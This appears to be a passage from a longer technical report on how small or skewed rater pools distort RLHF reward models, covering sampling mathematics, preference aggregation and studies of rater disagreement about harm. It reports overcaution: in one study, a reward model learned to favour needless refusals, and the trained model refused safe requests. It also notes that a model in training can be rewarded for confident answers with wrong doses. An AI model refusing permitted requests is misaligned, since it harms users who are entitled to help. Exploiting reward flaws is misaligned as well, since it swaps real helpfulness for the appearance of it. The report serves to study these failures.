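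Adding rules also adds mistakes. To continue the invented example, suppose a rule about medical advice leads raters to flag 50 more answers, of which 20 are harmful and 30 are harmless. Together the two rules catch 60% of the harmful answers instead of 40%, but 75 of the 135 flagged answers, or 56%, are harmless. The new rule may still be worth having if the 20 harmful answers contain dangerous doses, but it is harder to defend if they are only slightly misleading and the 30 harmless ones would have helped worried parents.

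Mu and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, but the first model trained on the ratings refused every safe request in the test. The raters had worked on similar safety tasks for several months. For each request, a rater collected four different answers and scored them from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal of a forbidden request scored 7, and an answer that contained forbidden material scored 1.

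The problem arose because the researchers asked for a varied set of answers to each request but did not specify how often the set for a safe request should include a refusal, which raters could then score low. Only about a third of the sets for safe requests included one. The training data contained 2,679 safe requests and the same number that called for a firm refusal, so refusals appeared as good answers about 2,700 times and as bad answers only about 900 times. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even though these safety ratings made up only 1% of its training data.

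Each score may have been correct, so someone checking the raters' work one answer at a time might not have found the problem. The researchers repaired the data by adding a refusal to every set of answers to a safe request. In tests, the next model still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with about 2% for a model trained without safety ratings.

Asking raters whether they understand the instructions will not reveal such gaps. All 19 of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Yet the team disagreed on more than a quarter of its comparisons. Instructions can seem clear to raters even when they interpret them differently or when a rule is missing.

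Long instructions are also hard to keep consistent. OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the InstructGPT project, and one published set contains an apparent contradiction. It tells raters to score how naturally an answer continues a given text from 0 to 2, but then defines the scores 1, 4 and 7. Further down, it gives a plausible continuation a 2, which would be close to the bottom of the seven-point scale. This looks like a remnant of an earlier version. Raters who noticed it could have asked in the shared chat room, but others might have scored good answers as bad ones.

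Rating instructions also cause a problem when they work as intended. According to Mu and colleagues, researchers try to make them specific enough for different raters to reach the same judgement. This is sensible for factual matters, such as whether a hotline number works in the user's country. On questions where reasonable people differ, raters end up applying the researchers' opinion instead of their own. A rater who has faced discrimination in housing might recognise at once what the landlord's letter is for, but if the instructions define discrimination as abusive language, she will have to pass it and the developer will have no record that she disagreed.

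Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2022 by largely letting its workers decide what was harmful. This lets raters object to things the developer never thought of. It also makes the choice of raters more important, because the instructions won't correct a blind spot that most raters share. A developer could combine the two approaches, with strict rules for facts and an open question about anything else that troubles the rater. Wang and colleagues suggest letting raters record a secondary concern, so that someone who flags nudity in a picture could also flag a stereotype. Somebody would still have to read the extra answers and act on them.

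Evidence on how much instructions matter is thin. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that the exact effect of different instructions on the ratings and the finished model needs more study. A direct test would give similar groups of raters the same answers with different instructions, then train a model on each set of ratings. Researchers found the hedging and the hotline case without such a comparison, because they happened to notice something odd. Mu and colleagues describe weekly reviews of raters' work as a way to look for gaps, but a reviewer who doesn't know the right dose of a child's medicine will miss the same mistake as the rater.

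## What mathematics says about small rater pools

Someone who knows the right dose can catch a dosing error only if she is in the pool and is assigned the answer that contains it. Simple probability is enough to calculate how often a small pool will lack such a person. Working out how the pool's ratings then affect the trained model takes more mathematics, much of it published since 2023.

### Who is missing from a pool

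Suppose a developer picks m raters at random from a population in which a share p has some relevant experience, such as living with liver disease. Each pick misses that group with probability 1 − p. If the picks are independent, the chance that the pool contains nobody from the group is

P(nobody from the group) = (1 − p)^m

A randomly drawn pool of 40 raters, about the size of the InstructGPT team, has a 67% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and a 13% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5%. A developer would need 299 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one person from the 1% group. There are many small groups, and if 20 groups of 1% each know about a different harm, a pool of 40 will miss about 13 of those harms on average.

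A larger rater pool makes it more likely that someone with a given disease judges at least one of a dataset's answers about it, though the chance for any single answer stays the same. Suppose 1% of potential raters have liver disease, and a dataset has 1,000 answers about it, each judged by one rater. Each answer has a 1% chance of reaching a rater with the disease, whether the pool has 40 people or 40,000. If a different rater judges each answer, about ten of the raters will have the disease, and at least one almost certainly will. If the same 40 people judge all 1,000, there is a 67% chance that none of them has the disease.

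Assuming that raters are picked at random tends to understate the chance of leaving a group out. If recruitment and screening cut a group's share of the people hired from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that a pool of 40 has none of its members rises from 13% to 36%. But the formula can also overstate the risk that a pool lacks relevant knowledge, since a nurse may know about liver disease without having it, and a developer can deliberately hire a pharmacist.

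### Why more labels do not replace more people

Now suppose that raters score how harmful an answer is. Each score is the population's average view, plus the rater's personal leaning, plus a slip or whim that affects only that score. Leanings differ between people with standard deviation s, and the random part has standard deviation e. If m randomly picked raters share n scores equally, their m leanings average out to a variance of s²/m and the n random parts to e²/n:

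variance of the pool's average = s²/m + e²/n

Suppose raters' leanings have a standard deviation of s = 1, and the slips in individual scores have a standard deviation of e = 2. With 40 raters and 30,000 scores, leanings contribute 0.025 to the variance and slips only 0.00013, so the standard error (the typical distance between the pool's average and the population's) is about 0.16. Collecting ten times as many scores from the same 40 people would still leave it at about 0.16. Spreading the original 30,000 scores over 400 people would cut it to about 0.05.

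OpenAI's researchers preferred a small team partly because they could explain the task properly. Hastily trained newcomers would probably make more mistakes, but that would hardly matter in this example, because the standard error would be under 0.06 even if the 400 people were twice as erratic, with e = 4. The case for a small team is stronger if newcomers all misread the instructions in the same way, because averaging their ratings would not remove the shared error.

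The same thing happens when raters choose between two answers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) considers labels that each come from a newly drawn person, in which case the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels. If the population divides 60/40, 30,000 such labels estimate the split to within about 0.3 percentage points. Forty people with fixed opinions estimate it to within about 8 points, however often the developer asks them. There is a 7% chance that most of the 40 side with the population's minority, and a 6% chance of a tie.

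Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a similar result for reward models, an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across all users. Collecting more labels per rater lowers this limit only to a certain point, and lowering it further takes more raters. For a fixed budget, the limit is lowest when every label comes from a different rater. In their experiments, a reward model that adapts to individuals predicted the choices of 500 held-out users better when it had learned from more raters. These raters and users were artificial, though, and each simply liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length.

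None of this helps with recruitment bias. If the people an agency can reach lean away from the population by an average of b, the expected squared error is

b² + s²/m + e²/n

With b = 0.5, the typical error is 0.52 for 40 raters and 0.50 for a million.

The formula also assumes that slips are equally likely in either direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a stable preference, because people asked unfamiliar questions make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, removing those raters should have changed far fewer verdicts, at least where the majority was clear. Some of what looks like e therefore leans in one direction, as b does.

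### The effective number of raters

So far every rater has done an equal share. When shares differ, the contribution of personal leanings to the variance is s² times the sum of the squared shares. An unequal pool is therefore as reliable as an equal pool of this size:

effective number of raters = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

Suppose 5 of 40 raters supply 80% of the labels, or 16% each, and the other 35 supply about 0.57% each. The squared shares add up to 0.129, so the effective number of raters is about 8. With s = 1, the standard error is 0.36, compared with 0.16 if all 40 had equal shares. At Anthropic in 2022, where roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, the effective number was at most 31, however many others took part. It was lower if those 20 did unequal amounts.

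Raters who work under the same conditions may share biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, borrow a correction from survey statistics, where researchers often interview people in clusters. If raters work in groups of k and the correlation within each group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and the pool is equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative because nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate language models. If each group copies its answers from one chatbot, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 raters are equivalent to five.

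Estimates of how many raters are enough differ, partly because researchers want to measure different things. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that estimates of how polarised people are about an item improve little beyond 20 raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number for one dataset of safety ratings rises from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracks each rater across items. Tracking individuals accounts for their stable leanings, as s does above. Even 100 raters per item would provide no information about the views of a group that recruiters never reached.

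### What training does with a split vote

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, which includes a warning, and 40% prefer answer B, which doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this split gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, about 0.41. Training with a drift penalty β then multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap/β), or 1.5^(1/β). If β is 0.1 and the starting model wrote both answers equally often, the new odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

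The next table shows the same calculation for other splits and penalties, again with equal starting odds. Each figure is how often the trained model gives the majority's answer.

| Drift penalty β | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 75% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Small biases grow in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressing work may shift raters' preferences. They give the example of a shift of 15 percentage points in a fifth of the ratings, which would move overall support for an answer from 50% to 53%. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would give that answer 77% of the time. They present the shift as a hypothesis to test, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that pushes many raters in one direction.

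*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and shows that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not prevent it. Stopping training early reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the end point of training is lopsided. The paper also points out that the drift penalty passes on the starting model's tendencies. In the 60/40 example, if the starting model wrote B ten times as often as A, the trained model would give A only 85% of the time.

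One proposed remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that a 60/40 split among raters produces a 60/40 split in the model's answers. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch between the model and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

For questions of harm, it isn't clear that a model should match the split among its raters. If 40% of them fail to notice a dangerous dose, nobody would want the model to recommend it 40% of the time. For questions of taste, Barreto and colleagues point out that if users divide 51/49, always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, while matching the split leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They would rather adapt the model to each user, but that does little for people who never use the model but are affected by its answers, like the rejected tenants in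 the example of the landlord's letter.

All these calculations assume that the reward model is trained on the 60/40 split. Many developers take a majority vote first, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Every record for this pair then favours A, as if the raters had been unanimous. These records alone put no upper limit on the reward gap.

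Where each comparison has only one label, an overall agreement rate still gives some idea of how divided the raters are. At OpenAI it was about 73%. Suppose that every item divides the pool equally, with a share q on the majority side. Two raters picked at random agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

The solution is q = 0.84, so about 16% of single labels would oppose the pool's majority. That is the minimum, and the real figure is higher because raters are more divided on some items than on others. If they agreed completely on some items and split almost evenly on the rest, it could approach 27%.

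A reward model can recover part of this lost disagreement because it learns from many similar questions. If 1,000 similar questions have one label each, and 600 labels favour a warning, the model can learn a preference of roughly 60%. But the model can't distinguish raters who belong to two firm camps from raters who each waver. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two per person are enough under fairly mild conditions.

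Suppose each rater judges two nearly identical pairs of responses. Raters with fixed preferences would choose the same way both times. If instead each rater picks the response with the warning with a probability of 60%, independently each time, the two choices would match only 52% of the time. A developer could run this check with little effort, provided the dataset records who gave each rating.

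### Hidden context and an old voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, lapses of judgement or goal. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company's chatbot advises school students on university applications. Most of its customers are well-off, so they would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

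Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 3.2 points per customer, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much is at stake for them.

With more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer from the set:

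Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to B) over the other answers B

The best-fitting reward model ranks answers by their observed average win rates, which are their Borda counts. Each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one, since otherwise raising or lowering its reward would reduce the error. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must put the answers in the same order as the observed win rates. This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

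Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and it can overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green and green above blue, while the other three rank blue above red and red above green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so a standard reward model would score red highest, although three of the five people prefer blue. Without green as an option, blue would win.

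The developer's choice of which answers to compare can change the result even if no rater changes their mind. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of an answer can also shift the rewards of the others. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the result may depend partly on how often each one turns up. A proposed correction gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

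Borda count also rewards insincere voting. If the three people who like blue falsely put red last, red falls to 4 wins and blue comes first with 6. Three people in a pool of thousands would rarely change the result this way, but a rater who supplies a large share of the comparisons might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the standard method works when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The reward model then ranks answers by their average benefit. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the benefit of mentioning the grant varies far more from person to person than the benefit of other content. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't claim that strong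 feelings should always count for more.

According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a 2025 analysis qualifies the comparison with Borda count by showing that training follows pairwise majorities when only one rater labels each comparison. This is limited reassurance for a small pool, because the recorded majority for each comparison is then one person's judgment.

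Majority preferences can also form a cycle, which no reward model can represent, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025). If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. When preferences vary widely, cycles become more likely as the number of possible answers grows, and a language model can write very many answers. Raters who all dislike the same dangerous answer would not produce a cycle that includes it. But if the population's preferences do form a cycle, hiring more raters will measure the cycle more accurately without removing it.

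### Giving an answer a range of scores

If one number hides disagreement, a reward model could give each answer a range of scores instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two such distributional reward models. One gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the other gives a probability for each of several fixed scores. In the mean-and-deviation model, the chance that raters prefer A to B is

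P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A large σ means that raters' verdicts on the answer vary in ways its text doesn't explain.

An artificial test shows the difference. The alternatives were numbers from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their own value to everyone, while those at 0.8 or above were equally likely to be worth twice their value or nothing. An alternative of 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count is 0.5, the same as that of an alternative worth 0.4 to everyone. The standard model's scores closely followed the Borda counts. The distributional models correctly gave a wide spread for the alternatives above 0.8.

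Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained the models on Anthropic's comparisons, in which workers had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harm. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in scores the text of the answers could explain. For the mean-and-deviation model, the result was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harm and 0.53 for the combined data. The lower combined figure reflects the mixture of goals, even though the models were never told which goal a worker had in mind. The figure may be lower for harm than for helpfulness because the workers had more varied ideas of harm, although careless ratings could have the same effect.

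A developer can use the spread of scores to rank answers more cautiously. Suppose answer A has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and answer B has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard reward model would favour B. If the developer instead ranks answers by the score they exceed 99% of the time, A gets about 0.5 and B about −1.1, so A ranks higher. Strong objections from a minority can then count against an answer that most raters like. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers this way, their models were less likely to prefer harmful replies to prompts designed to get round safety training.

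With a small pool, the spread is only as reliable as the raters. If none of them knows that an answer is dangerous, they may all approve of it, and the model will predict a high mean and a low spread. A distributional model can recover lost disagreement, but it can't detect a danger that no rater recognizes. A developer who treats low spread as a sign of safety could be badly misled.

### Features that the ratings never vary

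Reward models don't store a separate score for every answer. They learn which features of a text raters like, and apply this to new answers. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the formula for a comparison uses only the differences between the two answers:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Let feature 2 be 1 if an answer mentions liver disease and 0 if it doesn't. If both answers in every rated pair mention it, or neither does, the difference in this feature is always 0 and w₂ drops out of the calculation. Weights of −2, 0 and 2 then fit the ratings equally well. But with β at 0.5, the odds that the trained model mentions liver disease would fall by a factor of 55, stay the same or rise by a factor of 55. More ratings of the same kind would not determine w₂. In practice, it depends on what the reward model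 learned from its original training text and on technical settings chosen without regard to liver disease.

If the feature does vary but the raters ignore it, their choices are evidence that its weight is near 0, and training will mostly leave the starting model's habit alone. If raters find the extra sentence tedious, the weight will be negative and training will remove the warning.

Two features that always occur together cause a similar problem. Suppose that in every pair, the answer with the correct dose is also the more confident one. The ratings can then determine the sum of the two features' weights, but not how much of it belongs to each. If most of it goes to confidence, a confident answer with the wrong dose will score well. The raters never saw such an answer, but the language model can produce one during training and be rewarded for it. A stronger drift penalty makes this less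 likely if the starting model seldom writes such answers.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study this kind of gap in training prompts. They prove that if the features of the answers do not cover every direction in which answers can differ, no calculation can identify the true weights. The trained model can still do well if the uncovered part shrinks as the dataset grows. This result is encouraging for a dataset that keeps adding new subjects, but not for one in which the same 20 people keep raising the same ones. Li and colleagues also assume that the true rewards are known, so their proof does not account for raters' mistakes.

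*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A. Real reward models are more complex and can learn that a feature is good in one setting and bad in another. But any model that generalises must let its score for one answer affect its scores for others, and this can override even a unanimous preference.

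As a crude example, suppose all raters like an answer with one warning best, then an answer with none, then an answer with ten. A reward model that can only count warnings must give each one the same weight. The best fit to the three comparisons is a weight of about −0.36, because the two comparisons involving ten warnings have the most influence. The answer with no warning therefore scores higher than the answer with one, so training would discourage the single warning that every rater wanted. Halpern and colleagues report that a later proof extends the result to more flexible models, although neither proof shows how often this happens in practice.

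Developers can often fix these problems by changing which answers they show to raters, as Mu and colleagues did to reduce their model's needless refusals. For example, a developer could show raters pairs of answers that differ only in whether they mention liver disease, or confident answers with the wrong dose. This works only if someone first thinks of the feature to test and at least some raters know which answer is better.

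## How far people disagree about what is harmful

The more people disagree about what is harmful, the further a small pool of raters can stray from the population's view. Researchers measure this disagreement by showing the same items to many raters. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, an early study by Sap and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), showed that raters' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic.

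Other work suggests that raters' experience matters too. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters in neither group. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of Twitter images in which members of the community recognised gang-related items that specially trained social work students had missed. The students may have cared just as much about harm, but they knew less about what they were looking at.

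### A hundred raters on the same conversations

Most rating tasks use three to five people per item, too few to tell a 60/40 split from an 80/20 one. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES, a public collection of safety ratings, to show such splits clearly. Its conversations come from Google's work on LaMDA. In each, a person tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer within five turns.

The larger of its two sets has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each. The raters were 173 people, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, and each rated only some of the conversations. The smaller set has 350 conversations, and all 123 people in a separate American pool rated every one. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They analysed this set in more detail because its raters were better balanced.

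They then dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This probably removed a lot of careless ratings, but it could also have removed someone who sincerely found every conversation acceptable. Nearly half of the remaining 104 raters belonged to Generation Z.

Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the conversation unsafe. The 104 raters' overall verdicts were "safe" 61% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" 6%. These verdicts can hide disagreement about the reasons, because two raters could both choose "unsafe" when one objected to a racist remark and the other to the promotion of a brand.

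Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic traits influenced the ratings more than others. They also found that which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard reliability score, which corrects for chance agreement, while White raters agreed most when the researchers counted how many people chose the most popular answer. Both results can be true because a group that nearly always chooses "safe" will have a large majority on most items, even if its members rarely object to the same ones. Wang and colleagues report that White raters did choose "safe" more often than the others.

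### Ordinary raters and safety experts

Google's trust-and-safety experts, who write rating instructions and oversee safety evaluations, also judged the 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation and a group of five checked the label. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the majority verdict of the 104 ordinary raters.

Google's experts and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed on 119 conversations, or 34%, usually because the experts were stricter. The experts marked 175 conversations as unsafe, and the majority of ordinary raters passed 105 of them. The majority was stricter on only 14. When OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT, it looked for 75% agreement with its own researchers. The combined verdict of the 104 ordinary raters would have fallen short of that mark against Google's experts. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests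 that such a cutoff can exclude ordinary opinions.

In one disputed conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. Seventy of the 104 raters considered this safe, while the experts marked it as biased. In another, a user chatted about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the chatbot joined in. The experts marked this as unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although fireworks laws vary by US state.

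Ordinary raters' and experts' judgments had a correlation of about 0.96 for violent or gory conversations, but only about 0.25 for conversations on personal subjects. The correlation was also low for sexist and religious conversations. There were few conversations on each subject, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits the earlier examples of shocking and polite answers. A developer who checked raters mainly on gory conversations would conclude that they were nearly as good as experts, and might not notice how much the two groups differed on sexism.

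The experts cited bias based on inherited attributes about twice as often as ordinary raters (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias based on gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%). Ordinary raters more often cited harmful advice, and they objected more when the chatbot put up with abuse from the user.

Wang and colleagues argue that the two groups differ in expertise and that neither is simply less accurate. The experts know the company's policy, including parts based on confidential information, while ordinary raters know which remarks have hurt people like them. This argument is persuasive for the fireworks, which only a policy specialist would think to flag. It is less persuasive for the remark about Asian people, where a developer who trusted the majority would teach the model that it can leave a biased premise unchallenged. The experts' backgrounds are also unknown,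 so their stricter view of bias may come from their training or from who they are.

### Differences between groups and between individuals

One conversation in the set divided ethnic groups sharply. A user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. The next table gives the share of each group that called this unsafe, and the chance that at least two of three raters drawn at random from the group would call it unsafe. The last column shows how well the group agreed with the experts over all 350 conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

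| Raters | Called the lynching reply unsafe | Most of three call it unsafe | Agreement with experts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44% | 41% | 0.16 |
| Asian | 59% | 63% | 0.20 |
| Latino | 70% | 78% | 0.22 |
| Black | 71% | 80% | 0.21 |

The experts marked the reply as unsafe. With three raters per item, a common number, the recorded label would depend heavily on who was on duty.

Over the whole set, however, the groups look much more alike. Every group's agreement with the experts was low, and the margins of error overlapped in nearly all comparisons. Age and gender made little difference either. Agreement was 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women, and it ranged from 0.18 to 0.23 across the three age groups.

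By a rough estimate from the group percentages, about 95% of the variation in verdicts on the lynching reply was between people of the same ethnicity. When the four groups are weighted by size, about 61% of people called the reply unsafe. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is the share who say yes times the share who say no, which here is about 0.24. Differences between the four groups account for about 0.0125 of this, or 5%. The rest is variation within groups, and some of it must be carelessness. Wang and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate a gap between groups, so group differences probably account for a smaller share of the variance in most of the other conversations.

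A developer therefore can't assume that one Black rater or one Latino rater speaks for the group. But 5% of the variance can still have a large effect after training. Suppose raters choose between the cheerful reply and one that objects to the remark, and split as in the table. In the mixed pool, 61% prefer the objection. With a drift penalty of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would give the cheerful reply about 1% of the time. In an all-White pool, 44% prefer the objection, and the model would give the cheerful reply 92% of the time.

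Americans rated all 350 conversations in this set, and people in different countries may differ more. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of memes in five languages in which raters from different cultures differed substantially over what was hate speech. The paper's own benchmark, Pluralis, has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture, and neither is troubling alone. In one example, the picture shows a clock and the user asks whether to give it to someone. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral, so the gift is taboo. Another user asks about packing an e-cigarette, which is legal in most places but not in Singapore.

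Raters from elsewhere could all approve both plans, so the researchers recruited three local people to judge each answer. This closes many gaps in coverage, but the pools of raters are tiny. India had four raters each for Hindi, Tamil and English. All eight Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu, while the English raters were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. No Muslim would rate a Hindi answer that offends Muslims, although an attentive Hindu rater might still catch the problem.

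Parrish and colleagues report agreement among raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Language may not explain this gap, because the two sets of prompts had different raters. A data company supplied the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the project's own researchers, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean ones. The raters in Bangladesh and Singapore may have had similar backgrounds, so the high scores there don't show that people in those countries agree about harm.

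### The same rater, asked twice

A single round of ratings can't show whether people would give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this with two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers to ordinary and sensitive questions. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests are, from 0 to 100.

The researchers looked at pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of these pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main results give 20%, but an appendix that includes far more pairs gives 55%. The PRISM figures may also overstate the inconsistency, because 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main results involved a different question or answer, so the rater may have had a good reason to change the score.

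In 44 of the remaining cases, the question, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. When the question was whether Kanye West is a good role model, one rater gave the same neutral answer 87 and later 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

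These labels are the researchers' own interpretations. Of the 25 cases of a missing preference they found, 18 concerned small talk such as greetings and thanks, seven concerned plain facts such as the rules of geocaching, and none concerned contested values. People may well have views on a topic like racism even if they have no preference about small talk.

PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, the same rater's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first wording also scored about 15 points higher on average, so many raters' scores shifted in the same direction. In a pair about finding flaws in software, individual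 raters' scores shifted about as often, but the shifts cancelled out and the two averages were within about a point of each other.

To compare raters, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of that rater's scores

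A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters had ratios below 1. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the 13.19-point gap as the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

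The ratio may also penalise good judgement. A rater who sensibly gives 90 to a request for self-harm methods and 10 to a question about warning signs looks less consistent than one who gives 90 to every request about self-harm. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

The researchers then simulated small pools by repeatedly drawing five raters per request and taking the majority verdict. They report that leaving out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix lists 17 flips when only the steadier half voted and 11 when only the less steady half did, but not the total number of requests. The 18.6% could be 17 flips among about 91 requests, or all 28 among about 150. In the second case, leaving out the inconsistent raters would have flipped about 11%, so a fair number of verdicts would still have depended on which half voted.

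A developer can't easily avoid inconsistent raters by hiring certain kinds of people. In a model of 97 PluriHarms raters, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency. By that model's estimates, about half of the variance lay between themes and only about 11% between raters. Someone who is consistent on privacy may be inconsistent on self-harm, so a general screening test would miss much of the problem. This finding is about consistency, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that background affects how harmful people find something.

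### Three explanations and what they mean for a small pool

Two raters may disagree because at least one of them has no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. If such answers are random, the developer can average them out by collecting more ratings, even from a small pool. If the wording biases everyone in the same direction, as with the reactor, neither more ratings nor more raters will help, and the developer has to vary the wording.

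Raters' working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that move on to practical help. The strain might come from the prompts themselves or from earlier work moderating violent material. They have no data on this yet, but they predict the preference would grow with exposure. Ratings that stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in subject and instructions, would count against this prediction. A developer could check this with dated records of each rater's work. In a small team on one schedule, everyone's preferences might shift together, so the raters would still agree.

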